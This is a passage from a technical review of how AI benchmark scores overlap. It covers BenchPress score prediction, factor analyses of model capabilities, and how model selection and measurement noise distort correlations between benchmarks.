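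Much of the overlap reflects general performance rather than anything specific to robots or space. The first principal component accounts for 55% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks, so their participation ratio is at most 3.3. Navasardyan and Davtyan compared this component with the models' results on nine general benchmarks, including tests of document reading, academic knowledge and video understanding. It had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the first principal component of those nine, which they used as the measure of general performance.

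They then used regression to remove general performance from each of the 12 benchmarks. The average size of the correlations fell from 0.49 to 0.25, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6, out of 66. They conclude that roughly half of the agreement comes from general vision-language ability. The fraction would be larger if agreement were measured by shared variation, because halving a correlation cuts shared variation by about three quarters.

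Adjusting for general ability lowered the correlation between ERQA and EmbSpatial from 0.73 to 0.20, so that ability accounted for most of their agreement. After the adjustment, the two pointing benchmarks still correlated at 0.80, and EmbSpatial and CV-Bench at 0.78. These two pairs overlap in something more specific, which makes them better candidates for merging.

### Filling in missing scores

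Most public score matrices are too sparse to regress each benchmark on all the others. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected scores from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. After they dropped models and benchmarks with few results, their matrix covered 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with only 23% of its cells filled.

Correlations between pairs of benchmarks are unreliable when few models have scores on both. For almost every benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos could find another that correlated with it strongly, and the median correlation between a benchmark and its best match was 0.97. But some pairs had only five models in common. GDPval, which tests professional work, correlated at 0.99 with WideSearch, which tests web research, on five leading models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that this reflects the choice of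 models and not a meaningful relationship. If 100 unrelated benchmarks each shared five models with a given benchmark, there would be almost an even chance that at least one correlated with it at 0.97 or more, positively or negatively, by chance alone.

Their tool, BenchPress, instead uses all the known scores together. It assumes that a few patterns, common to all models and benchmarks, account for most of the matrix, and it uses the known scores to estimate them. It works in five steps:

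1. It converts each percentage score *s* to log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. On the new scale, a rise from 90% to 99% is as large as a rise from 50% to 92%. This helps because scores bunch together at the top of easy benchmarks and at the bottom of hard ones.
2. It rescales each benchmark to the same mean and spread.
3. It makes a first estimate of each score from the model's average and the benchmark's average.
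4. It corrects this estimate using two numbers for each model and two weights for each benchmark. The correction is the model's first number times the benchmark's first weight, plus the second number times the second weight. The program starts from random values, finds the best numbers for the models while keeping the weights fixed, then finds the best weights while keeping the numbers fixed, and repeats. A penalty on large values limits the fitting of noise.
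5. It converts the results back to ordinary scores.

Suppose a model is on average one standard deviation better than others, and its two numbers are 0.5 and −1. If a benchmark's weights are 0.4 and 0.3, multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a correction of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The model's predicted score is therefore 0.9 standard deviations above the benchmark's mean. If that mean corresponds to 50% and a standard deviation is one unit on the stretched scale, the predicted score is 71%.

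The table of corrections has rank 2, so every row is a mixture of the same two patterns. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that two numbers largely determine a model's scores across all benchmarks. BenchPress itself also uses a third number, the model's average.

They chose rank 2 because it gave the lowest error on hidden scores when they tested a simpler completion method without the averages. The result held on the stretched scale when they removed the 17 newest models and predicted each one from older models and some of its own scores. Models may still differ in more than two ways. With only about 31 scores per model and 20 per benchmark in the matrix, the estimate of a real third pattern could be noisy enough to make predictions worse.

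Their second piece of evidence is weaker. In parts of the matrix with no gaps, two components explained more than 90% of the variation. But these parts were small, ranging from 42 models on 4 benchmarks to 6 models on 13. Six models can differ along at most five components, so two will usually cover much of the variation.

### How accurate are the predictions?

To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the matrix. The median error was 4.6 points. Guessing each benchmark's average gave an error of about 10 points, and a simple adjustment for the model's overall strength reduced this to about 8. So most of the improvement came from patterns that a single ranking of models from strong to weak doesn't capture.

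The method also worked on two matrices built from other collections, HELM and Every Eval Ever. In the table, the simple guess is the benchmark's mean for the first matrix and its median for the other two.

| Source of scores | Models | Benchmarks | Error of a simple guess | BenchPress error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, May 2026 | 84 | 133 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| HELM | 83 | 207 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
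| Every Eval Ever | 653 | 498 | 7.0 | 2.9 |

An error in points is a poor measure of overlap between benchmarks unless it is compared with the error from a simple guess. BenchPress had a lower error on HELM than on the original matrix, but HELM scores were also easier to guess. Compared with a simple guess, BenchPress reduced the error by 30% on HELM, 54% on the original matrix and 59% on Every Eval Ever.

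Agreement in this matrix did not depend much on subject. Removing all the other benchmarks in the predicted benchmark's category made no detectable difference to the prediction error, but removing the benchmarks that correlated strongly with the predicted benchmark did. A coding score may therefore be about as predictable without other coding benchmarks as with them.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for a small set of benchmarks that best predicts scores on the rest. They started with none and repeatedly added whichever benchmark reduced the error most. The first five were GPQA Diamond (the hardest GPQA questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions in many subjects), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). With these five, the median error across a model's scores was 3.9 points. A set restricted to cheap benchmarks had a median error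 of 4.5 points.

Both figures are optimistic. The search chose the five benchmarks using the same scores it was predicting, so a search on another matrix might choose a different five. The calculation also counts the scores on the chosen benchmarks as predictions with zero error. These zero-error scores could make up as much as a sixth of the total, in which case about 60% of the real predictions would have errors larger than 3.9 points.

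Known scores also count as zero error in a more realistic test, in which BenchPress predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only data from models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores in total, so with ten known, almost half its errors were zero and its median error was 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 scores, and its error with ten known was 5.7. The 5.7-point error is a better guide for a developer who wants to run ten benchmarks and predict dozens more.

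### Can a prediction replace a test?

A predicted score with an error of 4 to 5 points can place a model roughly, but often can't separate close competitors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this by comparing pairs of models on the same benchmark, with at least one of the two scores predicted. When the true scores were at least 5 points apart, BenchPress put the models in the right order 92.1% of the time. Across all pairs that were not tied, the figure fell to 83.8%.

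The paper does not report accuracy for the close pairs alone, but its figures allow a rough estimate. About 23% of the pairs were less than 5 points apart. If the published percentages, which are medians across benchmarks, are treated as averages over all pairs, BenchPress ordered about 56% of these close pairs correctly, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

When BenchPress predicted a benchmark's hidden scores, its predicted top tenth of models typically included only 72% of the true top tenth. Its median error was 4.6 points, but a prediction needed a range about 27 points wide to include the true score 90% of the time.

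Some of this error comes from the data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeating a test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and switching evaluation software can change it by more than 5. Developers' own figures may also be too favourable. BenchPress predicts the score a public source would probably report, which may differ from the result of a carefully controlled test. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made the predictions, giving it the names of the models and benchmarks reduced its median error from 4.7 to 3.5 points, although it may have memorised some published results.

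BenchPress can also estimate which of its predictions are reliable. It bases this estimate on how much several prediction methods disagree, how many scores are known for the model and the benchmark, and how strongly each of the two correlates with its closest match in the matrix. For the fifth of predictions rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points. A developer could accept those predictions and run the benchmarks whose predicted scores are less reliable.

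Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that even an accurate prediction does not make a benchmark unnecessary. Running a benchmark can show where a model fails, whether it was trained on the questions and how it performs on new kinds of data. A prediction assumes that the model follows the same patterns as earlier ones, so it is least useful when a model has an unusual weakness, which tests are often meant to find. BenchPress is unreliable for models whose strengths and weaknesses are unlike those of any other model in the matrix. It also reproduces the faults of a badly designed benchmark, because it predicts the score the benchmark would give.

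The predictions also depend on people continuing to run the benchmarks. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's test, BenchPress predicted scores for the newest third of models less accurately after learning from the oldest third than after learning from the middle third. If developers stopped running every benchmark that is now predictable, the matrix would become outdated and the predictions would get worse. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say the two-pattern structure describes the current data and may not hold for future models. On an August 2026 update of the matrix, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the same method had a median error of 4.4 points.

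## Do the scores reflect one ability or several?

A few patterns account for most of the differences between models' benchmark scores, which is why BenchPress could fill in missing scores with only two corrections per model. Psychologists developed factor analysis to explain patterns like these in human test results by attributing the correlations between tests to unobserved variables called factors. Factor analysis of AI benchmark scores often yields a general factor, on which nearly every test depends. That factor could be a single ability, but several other processes would produce the same correlations.

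### The factor model

The factor model is an equation for an AI system's test scores:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*.

Here *x* is the list of the system's scores and *f* is the list of its values on the factors. *L* is a table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, a loading is the correlation between a test and a factor. *e* is the part of each score that the factors do not explain. It combines random noise with real differences that affect only one test.

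Suppose a single factor has loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tests. A system that is one standard deviation above average on the factor should score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 standard deviations above average on the tests, plus or minus some error. The equation assumes that errors on different tests are unrelated, so the tests correlate only because of the factor. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, which is 0.72 for the first two. In practice, analysts start from the correlations and look for the loadings that best reproduce them.

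The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor explains. In the example, the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. The first principal component of the same tests explains more, 76%, because it includes some of the variation specific to single tests, while the factor covers only what the tests share.

Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable. Studies that use factor analysis also differ in whether they report a percentage of the total variation or of the shared variation. The factor in the example explains 65% of the total but 100% of the shared variation. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) tested models on eight tasks in Danish in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*. They reported that one factor explains 95% of the variation and one principal component explains 75%. On the same standardised scores, a single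 factor cannot explain more of the total variation than the first principal component does, so the 95% probably refers to shared variation.

Factor analysis can be exploratory or confirmatory. In an exploratory analysis, every test may load on every factor, and the researcher interprets the factors afterwards. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides in advance which tests depend on which factors, fixes the other loadings at zero and checks whether the resulting model fits the data. A poor fit can show that the researcher's theory is wrong.

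In exploratory analysis, different sets of factors can fit the same correlations equally well. The earlier example had two groups of five tests, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and 0.6 between them. One solution has a general factor that explains 70% of the total variation and a second factor, which separates the groups, that explains 10%. Another has two uncorrelated factors that explain 40% each, with each factor mainly reflecting one group. Both reproduce every correlation exactly. Switching between such solutions is called rotation, and researchers usually choose the solution that is easiest to interpret. The size of the largest factor therefore depends partly on that choice.

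### One factor, three or eight?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They interpreted the factors as comprehension (33% of the variation), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Language modelling here means predicting the next piece of a text. The factors were not independent. For example, the correlation between comprehension and reasoning was 0.51.

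With so few models, the fit was poor. The analysis scored 0.70 on the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1 and by convention should be at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, grouped the tasks in much the same way. But the language-modelling factor may partly reflect a difference in scoring, because its main tasks are scored on how well a model predicts text, and most of the others on the answers it gives.

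Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, first ran a confirmatory analysis of 591 models on 12 tests. They borrowed four abilities from a theory of human intelligence (reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge) and placed a general factor above them. This structure failed because the best-fitting solution included negative variances, which are impossible.

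Ilić and Gignac then fitted a revised structure, with a general factor for all 12 tests, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. It fitted acceptably, with a comparative fit index of 0.984. However, they had developed it on the same data, so its fit is weaker evidence than a good fit for their original theory would have been.

The general factor explained 65.6% of the total variation, compared with 40% to 50% in typical studies of people. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their narrow range of tests may have inflated the general factor. Nine of the 12 tests used questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or more. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or "achievement",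 meaning expertise acquired in training.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used principal components instead of factors. Among 77 models on eight benchmarks, the first component captured nearly 80% of the variation and the first three together about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. The paper quotes a figure of 85% for Ilić's general factor, but that comes from an earlier version of Ilić's study, posted in 2023, and the published figure is 65.6%.

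More recent studies also disagree about the number of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks and labelled them as skills, such as general language understanding, comprehension of long documents and graduate-level reasoning.

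The eight factors may not be eight separate abilities. Maimon and colleagues chose the number partly by keeping components with eigenvalues above 1. In random data with 60 models and 44 tests, the largest eigenvalue would be about 3.4, so this cut-off can keep components that chance could produce. Some of the factors are also weak. The highest loading on the social and ethical judgement factor is 0.38, so it explains only 14% of the variation in the test most closely related to it.

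The factors also partly follow the format of the answers. Maimon and colleagues note that tasks with a fixed set of answers mostly load on different factors from tasks that require written text. Their rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated and favours high loadings on only a few tests per factor. This tends to split a general factor into several smaller ones, so their result is compatible with a large general factor.

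Maimon and colleagues argue that factor analysis recovers skills better than principal components do. They base this partly on a comparison with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. For 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ranking, compared with 0.28 for the average of the eight principal components. But a plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation than either, at about 0.86. An average of eight principal components is also a poor summary of a model, because it gives the smallest component as much weight as the largest.

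*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, analysed data from an index of 39 benchmarks, keeping only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component captured about half the variation, and its weights were positive and fairly even. The second component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Its weights were positive for agent tasks and negative for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

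| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Factors or components | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Exploratory factor analysis | 3 | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis, revised | 1 general, 1 smaller | 65.6% (general factor) |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | 3 | Nearly 80% (first), about 97% (all three) |
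| Kearns, ordinary model | 4,395 | 19 | Exploratory factor analysis | 5 | 72% and 16% of shared variation (largest two) |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Exploratory factor analysis | 8 | 85% cut-off for all eight together |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 1 general | – |
| Epoch AI | Not stated | Up to 39 | Principal components | 1, plus a borderline second | About half (first) |

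Studies differ more in the number of factors they report than in the underlying pattern of correlations between tasks. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56, even though they reported three factors. Ilić and Gignac found an average of 0.73. Much of the difference in the number of factors comes from the choice of tests, cut-off and rotation.

### Is the general factor just model size?

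Models with more parameters, the values a model learns in training, usually score higher on most benchmarks, so a general factor might simply reflect size. Kearns tested this with the scores of 4,395 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 of the reasoning tasks in BBH. Parallel analysis suggested five factors. In an ordinary factor model, the largest of these accounted for 72% of the shared variation and the next for 16%.

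Kearns then made two changes. One was to transform the scores. If *s* is the share of questions a model answers correctly and *c* is the share it would get right by guessing, the new score depends on log((*s* − *c*)/(1 − *s*)). Like the transformation in BenchPress, this stretches both ends of the scale, but the lower end is now the guessing rate instead of zero.

The other change let a model's size influence its factor values. Each value became a weight times the logarithm of the model's size, plus a remainder that size does not predict. The program estimated a separate weight for each factor. With both changes, the largest factor accounted for 41% of the shared variation, the second for 36% and the third for 14%.

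Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion that disappears once the analysis includes size. But another analysis in the thesis, which transformed the scores and left out size, gave almost the same results.

| Scores | Size included? | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

So the dominant factor had already split before Kearns added size. The transformation preserves the order of models that score above the guessing rate on a task, so the split could have happened without any change in how the tasks rank those models. Rotation may also have contributed. In the example of two groups of five tests, rotation alone changes the factors' shares of the shared variation from 88% and 12% to 50% each.

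Other results in the thesis give better evidence about the effect of model size. Kearns predicted each task's scores from size and analysed what was left over. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.7 to 9.3, or from 62% to 49% of the variation across the 19 tasks. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks, but a large common component remains after removing its effect.

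Size also predicted only 47% of the variation in the ordinary model's dominant factor. Adding size did improve the Akaike information criterion, which balances a model's fit against its complexity. Kearns's full model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than principal components did (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

None of this shows that size causes the general factor. Larger models may also be newer, have more training data or come from developers with more resources, and any of these could raise their scores. Kearns states that the analysis does not support causal conclusions. The number of parameters is also an incomplete measure of scale. A small model trained on a lot of data can outperform a larger one trained on little, so removing the effect of size does not remove the whole effect of scale.

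Ruan and colleagues measured scale by training compute, the total amount of calculation in training, which depends on both model size and the amount of data. They compared models within families, whose members have similar designs and training methods. In each family, the first principal component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which predicted more than 90% of its variation. This is stronger evidence that scale raises general performance, because fewer other things differ between the models. However, many families have only three to five sizes, and a straight line often fits so few points well.

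Even if scale causes most of the general factor, it might do so by improving many separate abilities. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted four abilities to benchmark scores and found that mathematical skill was strongly associated with the amount of training data, while common-sense reasoning and performance on BBH were more closely linked to model size. If developers usually increase data and size together, these abilities would rise together and look like a single ability.

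### From one factor to one ability

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can improve their models only by raising it. In a "contingent" world, models have many distinct abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. Scores still rise together because developers work on all the abilities at once, since customers want models that can do everything.

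The factor equation fits both a world where models have one general ability and a contingent world where their abilities are separate. In the contingent world, *f* measures something like a developer's money, data and skill. Epoch AI cites AlphaGo as a precedent for separate abilities, because it was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Its precedent for a general ability is early language models, which learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

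Psychologists have long debated the same problem, and two of their theories explain a general factor without a general ability. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed the first, now called sampling theory, in 1916. In his account, the mind contains a very large number of small, independent elements, and each test uses some of them. Two tests correlate because they use some of the same elements.

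Suppose one test uses a random share *p* of the elements and another uses a random share *q*. On average, both tests use a share *pq* of the elements. If each score is the sum of the elements its test uses, the correlation between the scores is *pq* / (√*p* × √*q*) = √(*pq*). Three tests that use 81%, 64% and 49% of the elements therefore have the same correlations as the three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. One factor fits them perfectly, even though it reflects many independent elements rather than a single ability. In a language model, the elements might be facts and procedures learned in training.

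The other theory is mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. In this account, abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. A child who reads better learns more words, for instance, and knowing more words makes reading easier. In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at the level it would have reached alone plus a fraction *m* of the other's level:

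*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *m**x*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *m**x*₁.

If the starting limits *K*₁ and *K*₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the final abilities correlate at 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is 0.8 when *m* = 0.5. For AI models, the equivalent would be training in which progress at programming makes logical reasoning easier to learn, and vice versa.

Some evidence counts against the strictest version of the deep reading, in which developers can only raise one ability. If that were true, models would not have consistent profiles of strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. This evidence is weak because the component is barely distinguishable from noise.

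Burnell and colleagues found a clearer contrast. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on the language-modelling factor (−0.50), so the two factors can't reflect a single ability. But neither result rules out a strong general ability alongside narrower ones.

### What would separate the explanations?

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that they were not trained on. If the results correlated with the general component, the contingent reading would be less plausible, because no developer would have worked on that task. The other three explanations could account for such a correlation. Epoch AI also points out two practical problems. Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, and benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which biases the set of tests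 available for comparison.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this test by adapting three psychological tests for AI models. In one, the model sorts cards and must work out a hidden rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes. In another, it must find tokens hidden in boxes without searching the same box unnecessarily, and in the third it must complete visual patterns. Scores correlated positively with those on standard benchmarks, though the researchers conclude that the tests also measure distinct abilities. This is only modest evidence against the contingent reading, because the study covered just ten models and the training data probably includes descriptions of the original tests, which are decades old.

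Their results also show why a weak correlation would be hard to interpret. In the box-searching task, GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw only images and 0.989 when it also received a text description that added no new information about the boxes. A model can therefore fail an unfamiliar test because of the format, even when it can do the reasoning the test requires.

A controlled training experiment would be more informative because the explanations predict different results for it. Researchers could train one copy of a model on a single skill and another copy on an ordinary mix of data for the same amount of time, testing both repeatedly on many benchmarks.

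| Explanation | Expected effect of training on one skill |
|---|---|
| One general ability | Scores rise on all tests, most on those with high loadings |
| Sampling theory | Scores rise on tests that use the same elements |
| Mutualism | The trained skill improves first, and the skills it supports improve as training continues |
| Separate abilities | Only the trained skill improves |

The experiment would need several tests of the trained skill in different formats, because a gain on just one could come from learning its format. Researchers would also need to train different copies of the model on different skills, because training a skill that uses most of the elements in Thomson's sampling theory would raise nearly all scores, just as improving a general ability would. If there is one general ability, the pattern of gains on the other tests should be the same whichever skill is trained,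 but under sampling theory it should change with the skill.

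## How much does the answer depend on the models tested?

The correlations used to count abilities can change with the choice of models, sometimes enough to reverse sign. Across the 4,576 models on the second Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a rank correlation of about 0.5 between MATH and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The correlation was −0.64 among the 188 models with public scores on the separate parts of each benchmark, a subset that over-represents well-known models.

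Six of the 15 benchmark pairs had clearly negative correlations in the subset, while all 15 were positive in the full set. BBH and MMLU-Pro agreed equally closely in both.

The reversal matters to anyone who averages the scores. If two tests correlate at *r*, the correlations of any positively weighted average with the two tests cannot both exceed √((1 + *r*)/2). For MATH and MuSR, this limit is 0.87 across the whole leaderboard and 0.42 among the 188 models. An average that summarises both tests well across the leaderboard could therefore be a poor guide to at least one of them in the subset.

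### Mixing large and small models

Larger models do better on most benchmarks, so a set of models of many sizes tends to produce positive correlations. Suppose size accounts for a share *s* of the variation in each of two tests, and models of the same size have scores that correlate at *w*. The overall correlation is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)*w*.

With *s* = 0.7 and *w* = −0.6, this comes to 0.52, so a strong trade-off at every size would look like agreement in the combined data. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and Sha and Zhao attribute the MATH–MuSR reversal to it in their introduction.

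Their own results show that size is only part of the explanation. If size explained everything, adjusting for it would make the correlation in the full set negative. For the 3,502 models of known size, the adjustment lowered the correlation only to 0.32. By the formula above, size accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in each test. In the subset, the adjustment barely changed the correlation, from −0.635 to −0.625. Sha and Zhao also found a positive correlation in every subgroup of the full leaderboard they examined, including groups of similar size.

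The rest of the reversal seems to come from how models entered the subset or how developers trained them. Selection alone can create a trade-off. Suppose two skills are unrelated, but only models with a high total score become well known. A well-known model that is weak at one skill must then be strong at the other. If both skills follow a bell curve, keeping the top tenth of models by total score produces a correlation of −0.71 between the skills. Nobody has shown that this happened with the 188 models, but such selection would explain why the trade-off is missing from the full leaderboard.

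Adjusting for model size affected other pairs in the subset very differently. The correlation between BBH and MATH went from −0.21 to almost zero, while the one between IFEval and MMLU-Pro went from −0.15 to −0.48. An analyst therefore can't predict from the raw correlation whether mixing models of different sizes is creating a trade-off or hiding one.

### Effective numbers among the strongest models

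People choosing between leading models care most about how much tests overlap among those models, where effective numbers are usually higher. Wang calculated participation ratios for all the models in three sets of tests, and again for the half with the best average scores. One set was LiveBench, a mixture of coding, language and instruction-following tasks. Another combined the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard with six older ones.

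| Tests | All models | Top half |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 6 benchmarks | 1.88 (458 models) | 2.86 (229 models) |
| Extended set, 12 benchmarks | 2.11 (295 models) | 4.80 (148 models) |
| LiveBench, 7 tasks | 2.63 (37 models) | 4.74 (19 models) |

The ratio was 1.78 for all 4,576 models on the full leaderboard, 2.45 for the top half and 3.94 for the top tenth.

Keeping only models with high averages removes much of the variation in overall strength, which dominates the first component, but leaves other differences largely intact. This alone raises the participation ratio, so the increases above don't show that strong models have more varied abilities than weak ones. If the scores follow a bell curve and all the correlations are equal, the top half of models has only 36% of the original variation in average score. For six tests with a participation ratio of 1.88, the first eigenvalue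 falls from 4.31 to 1.57 while the other five stay at 0.34, and the ratio rises to 3.5. The same calculation gives a ratio of 4.5 for the 12 benchmarks.

Wang's actual figures were 2.86 and 4.80, so selection alone could account for most or all of the increase. This estimate is rough because real correlations are unequal. Wang's other checks also give reason for caution. In the top half of the extended set, only two components were larger than those in shuffled data, compared with one among all the models. On LiveBench's 19 strongest models, no component passed a parallel analysis. Seven unrelated tests taken by 19 models would have a participation ratio of about 5, so the observed 4.74 is close to what chance alone would produce.

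One of Wang's comparisons, which used Epoch AI's data on 31 benchmarks, shows little sign of a real fall in the effective number when only the strongest models are included. The number was 7.12 for 49 models and 5.71 for the strongest 25, but a smaller matrix has a lower random baseline, and the two results are 37% and 41% of their baselines. Wang filled gaps in this matrix with average scores and treats the figures as only indicative.

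Sha and Zhao found a more complicated pattern on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They sorted the models by average score and calculated the participation ratio for successive groups of 500. The ratio was 2.65 for the weakest group, fell to 1.40 among fairly strong models and rose again to 2.52 among the strongest. Sampling chance does not explain the recovery, because repeated random samples of 300 models gave an average of 1.60 for the fairly strong group and 2.68 for the strongest. Sha and Zhao suggest that leading developers differ more in their training, with some emphasising reasoning and others instruction following or knowledge.

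They interpret the earlier fall as a sign that scores become more positively correlated as models improve. That is unlikely within groups this narrow. Models in the same group have nearly the same average, so a model that scores higher on one benchmark must score lower on others. If scores on two tests always add up to the same total, their correlation is −1 and the participation ratio is 1. A ratio of 1.40 could therefore reflect one dominant trade-off instead of general agreement. The groups also differ in spread as well as ability, because 500 models at either end of the leaderboard usually cover a wider range of averages than 500 in the crowded middle.

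Wang's figure of 3.94 and Sha and Zhao's figure of 2.52 come from testing nearly the same models. They probably differ partly because Wang rescaled the benchmark scores to have equal spread and Sha and Zhao apparently did not.

Strong models can also make a benchmark look less varied because they pass almost everything. On SWE-bench Verified, the participation ratio fell by 28% as the share of tasks that agents solved rose from 25% to 66%. The decline disappeared when Sha and Zhao looked only at the 70 tasks on which the variation between agents had stayed about the same.

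### Noise that looks like diversity

Narrowing the range of ability also makes noise a larger share of the variation in scores. Suppose models' true scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 points and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 5. The variances are 225 and 25, so the test's reliability, the share of variance that comes from real differences between models, is 225/250, or 0.9. Among the top tenth of models, the true scores would have a standard deviation of only about 6 points. The errors would be as large as before, so reliability would fall to about 0.6.

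Low reliability lowers observed correlations, because independent errors add to the variation in each test but not to the variation the tests share. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If ten tests truly correlate at 0.95 and each has a reliability of 0.6, their observed correlations are 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57. The participation ratio rises from 1.1 to 2.5, although the tests measure almost the same thing.

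Noise may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found weaker correlations between skills among the strongest multimodal models. They also needed more questions to reproduce the ranking of those models, which lower reliability would cause. For RealWorldQA, they needed nearly 80% of the questions. They advise against including models that do badly at everything, because these make all skills look alike. Excluding them narrows the range of ability, so analysts who do this should check the reliability of the remaining scores.

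### Correcting for unreliability

Spearman's 1904 correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, which in the example gives 0.57/0.6, or 0.95. To estimate a benchmark's reliability, analysts often split its questions in half and correlate the models' scores on the two halves. If that correlation is *h*, the reliability of the full benchmark is about 2*h*/(1 + *h*), which is higher than *h* because a longer test is less noisy. For example, if the halves correlate at 0.43, the full benchmark's reliability is about 0.6.

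The reliabilities of two noisy tests also limit how strongly their scores can correlate. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, two measures have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90. They can't be expected to correlate above 0.85, even if they measure the same thing.

The correction becomes erratic when reliability is low. If the true reliability of both tests is 0.3 but is estimated at 0.15 from a small sample, the corrected correlation doubles. It can also exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), the corrected correlation between two measures calculated from a model's training exceeded 1 in absolute value for 70 of the 100 image classes in CIFAR-100. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), one version of the correction gave a value above 1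 in 42% of random resamples for a peer-review task.

*Measured or Real?* proposes a safer procedure. It corrects a correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divides by the upper ends of their confidence intervals instead of the estimates. The correction is then smaller and may not remove all the effect of noise. Small samples also call for wider confidence intervals around the corrected value. The commonly used intervals miss the true correlation too often, so Moss (2019) offers a conservative method in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*.

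The reliability must come from the same models as the correlation. If an analyst studied the top tenth of models in the example but used the reliability of 0.9 from the full population, the corrected correlation would be only 0.63, and the ten nearly identical tests would still have a participation ratio of 2.2. The correction also assumes that errors on different tests are unrelated. If a formatting problem lowers a model's scores on both tests, it creates a correlation that the correction then enlarges.

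### Related models are not independent observations

Even if every score is perfectly reliable, a score matrix can provide less evidence than its number of models suggests, because many models on public leaderboards are variants of a few base models. Variants of the same base model tend to have similar results, so each extra one adds little information about how two benchmarks are related in general.

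Suppose 150 models come from 15 families of ten, and scores within a family correlate at 0.6 on each of two unrelated benchmarks. Testing all 150 would estimate the correlation between the benchmarks about as precisely as testing 35 independent models (150/(1 + 9 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 35). The estimate would typically fall within about 0.33 of the true value of zero, compared with 0.16 for 150 independent models.

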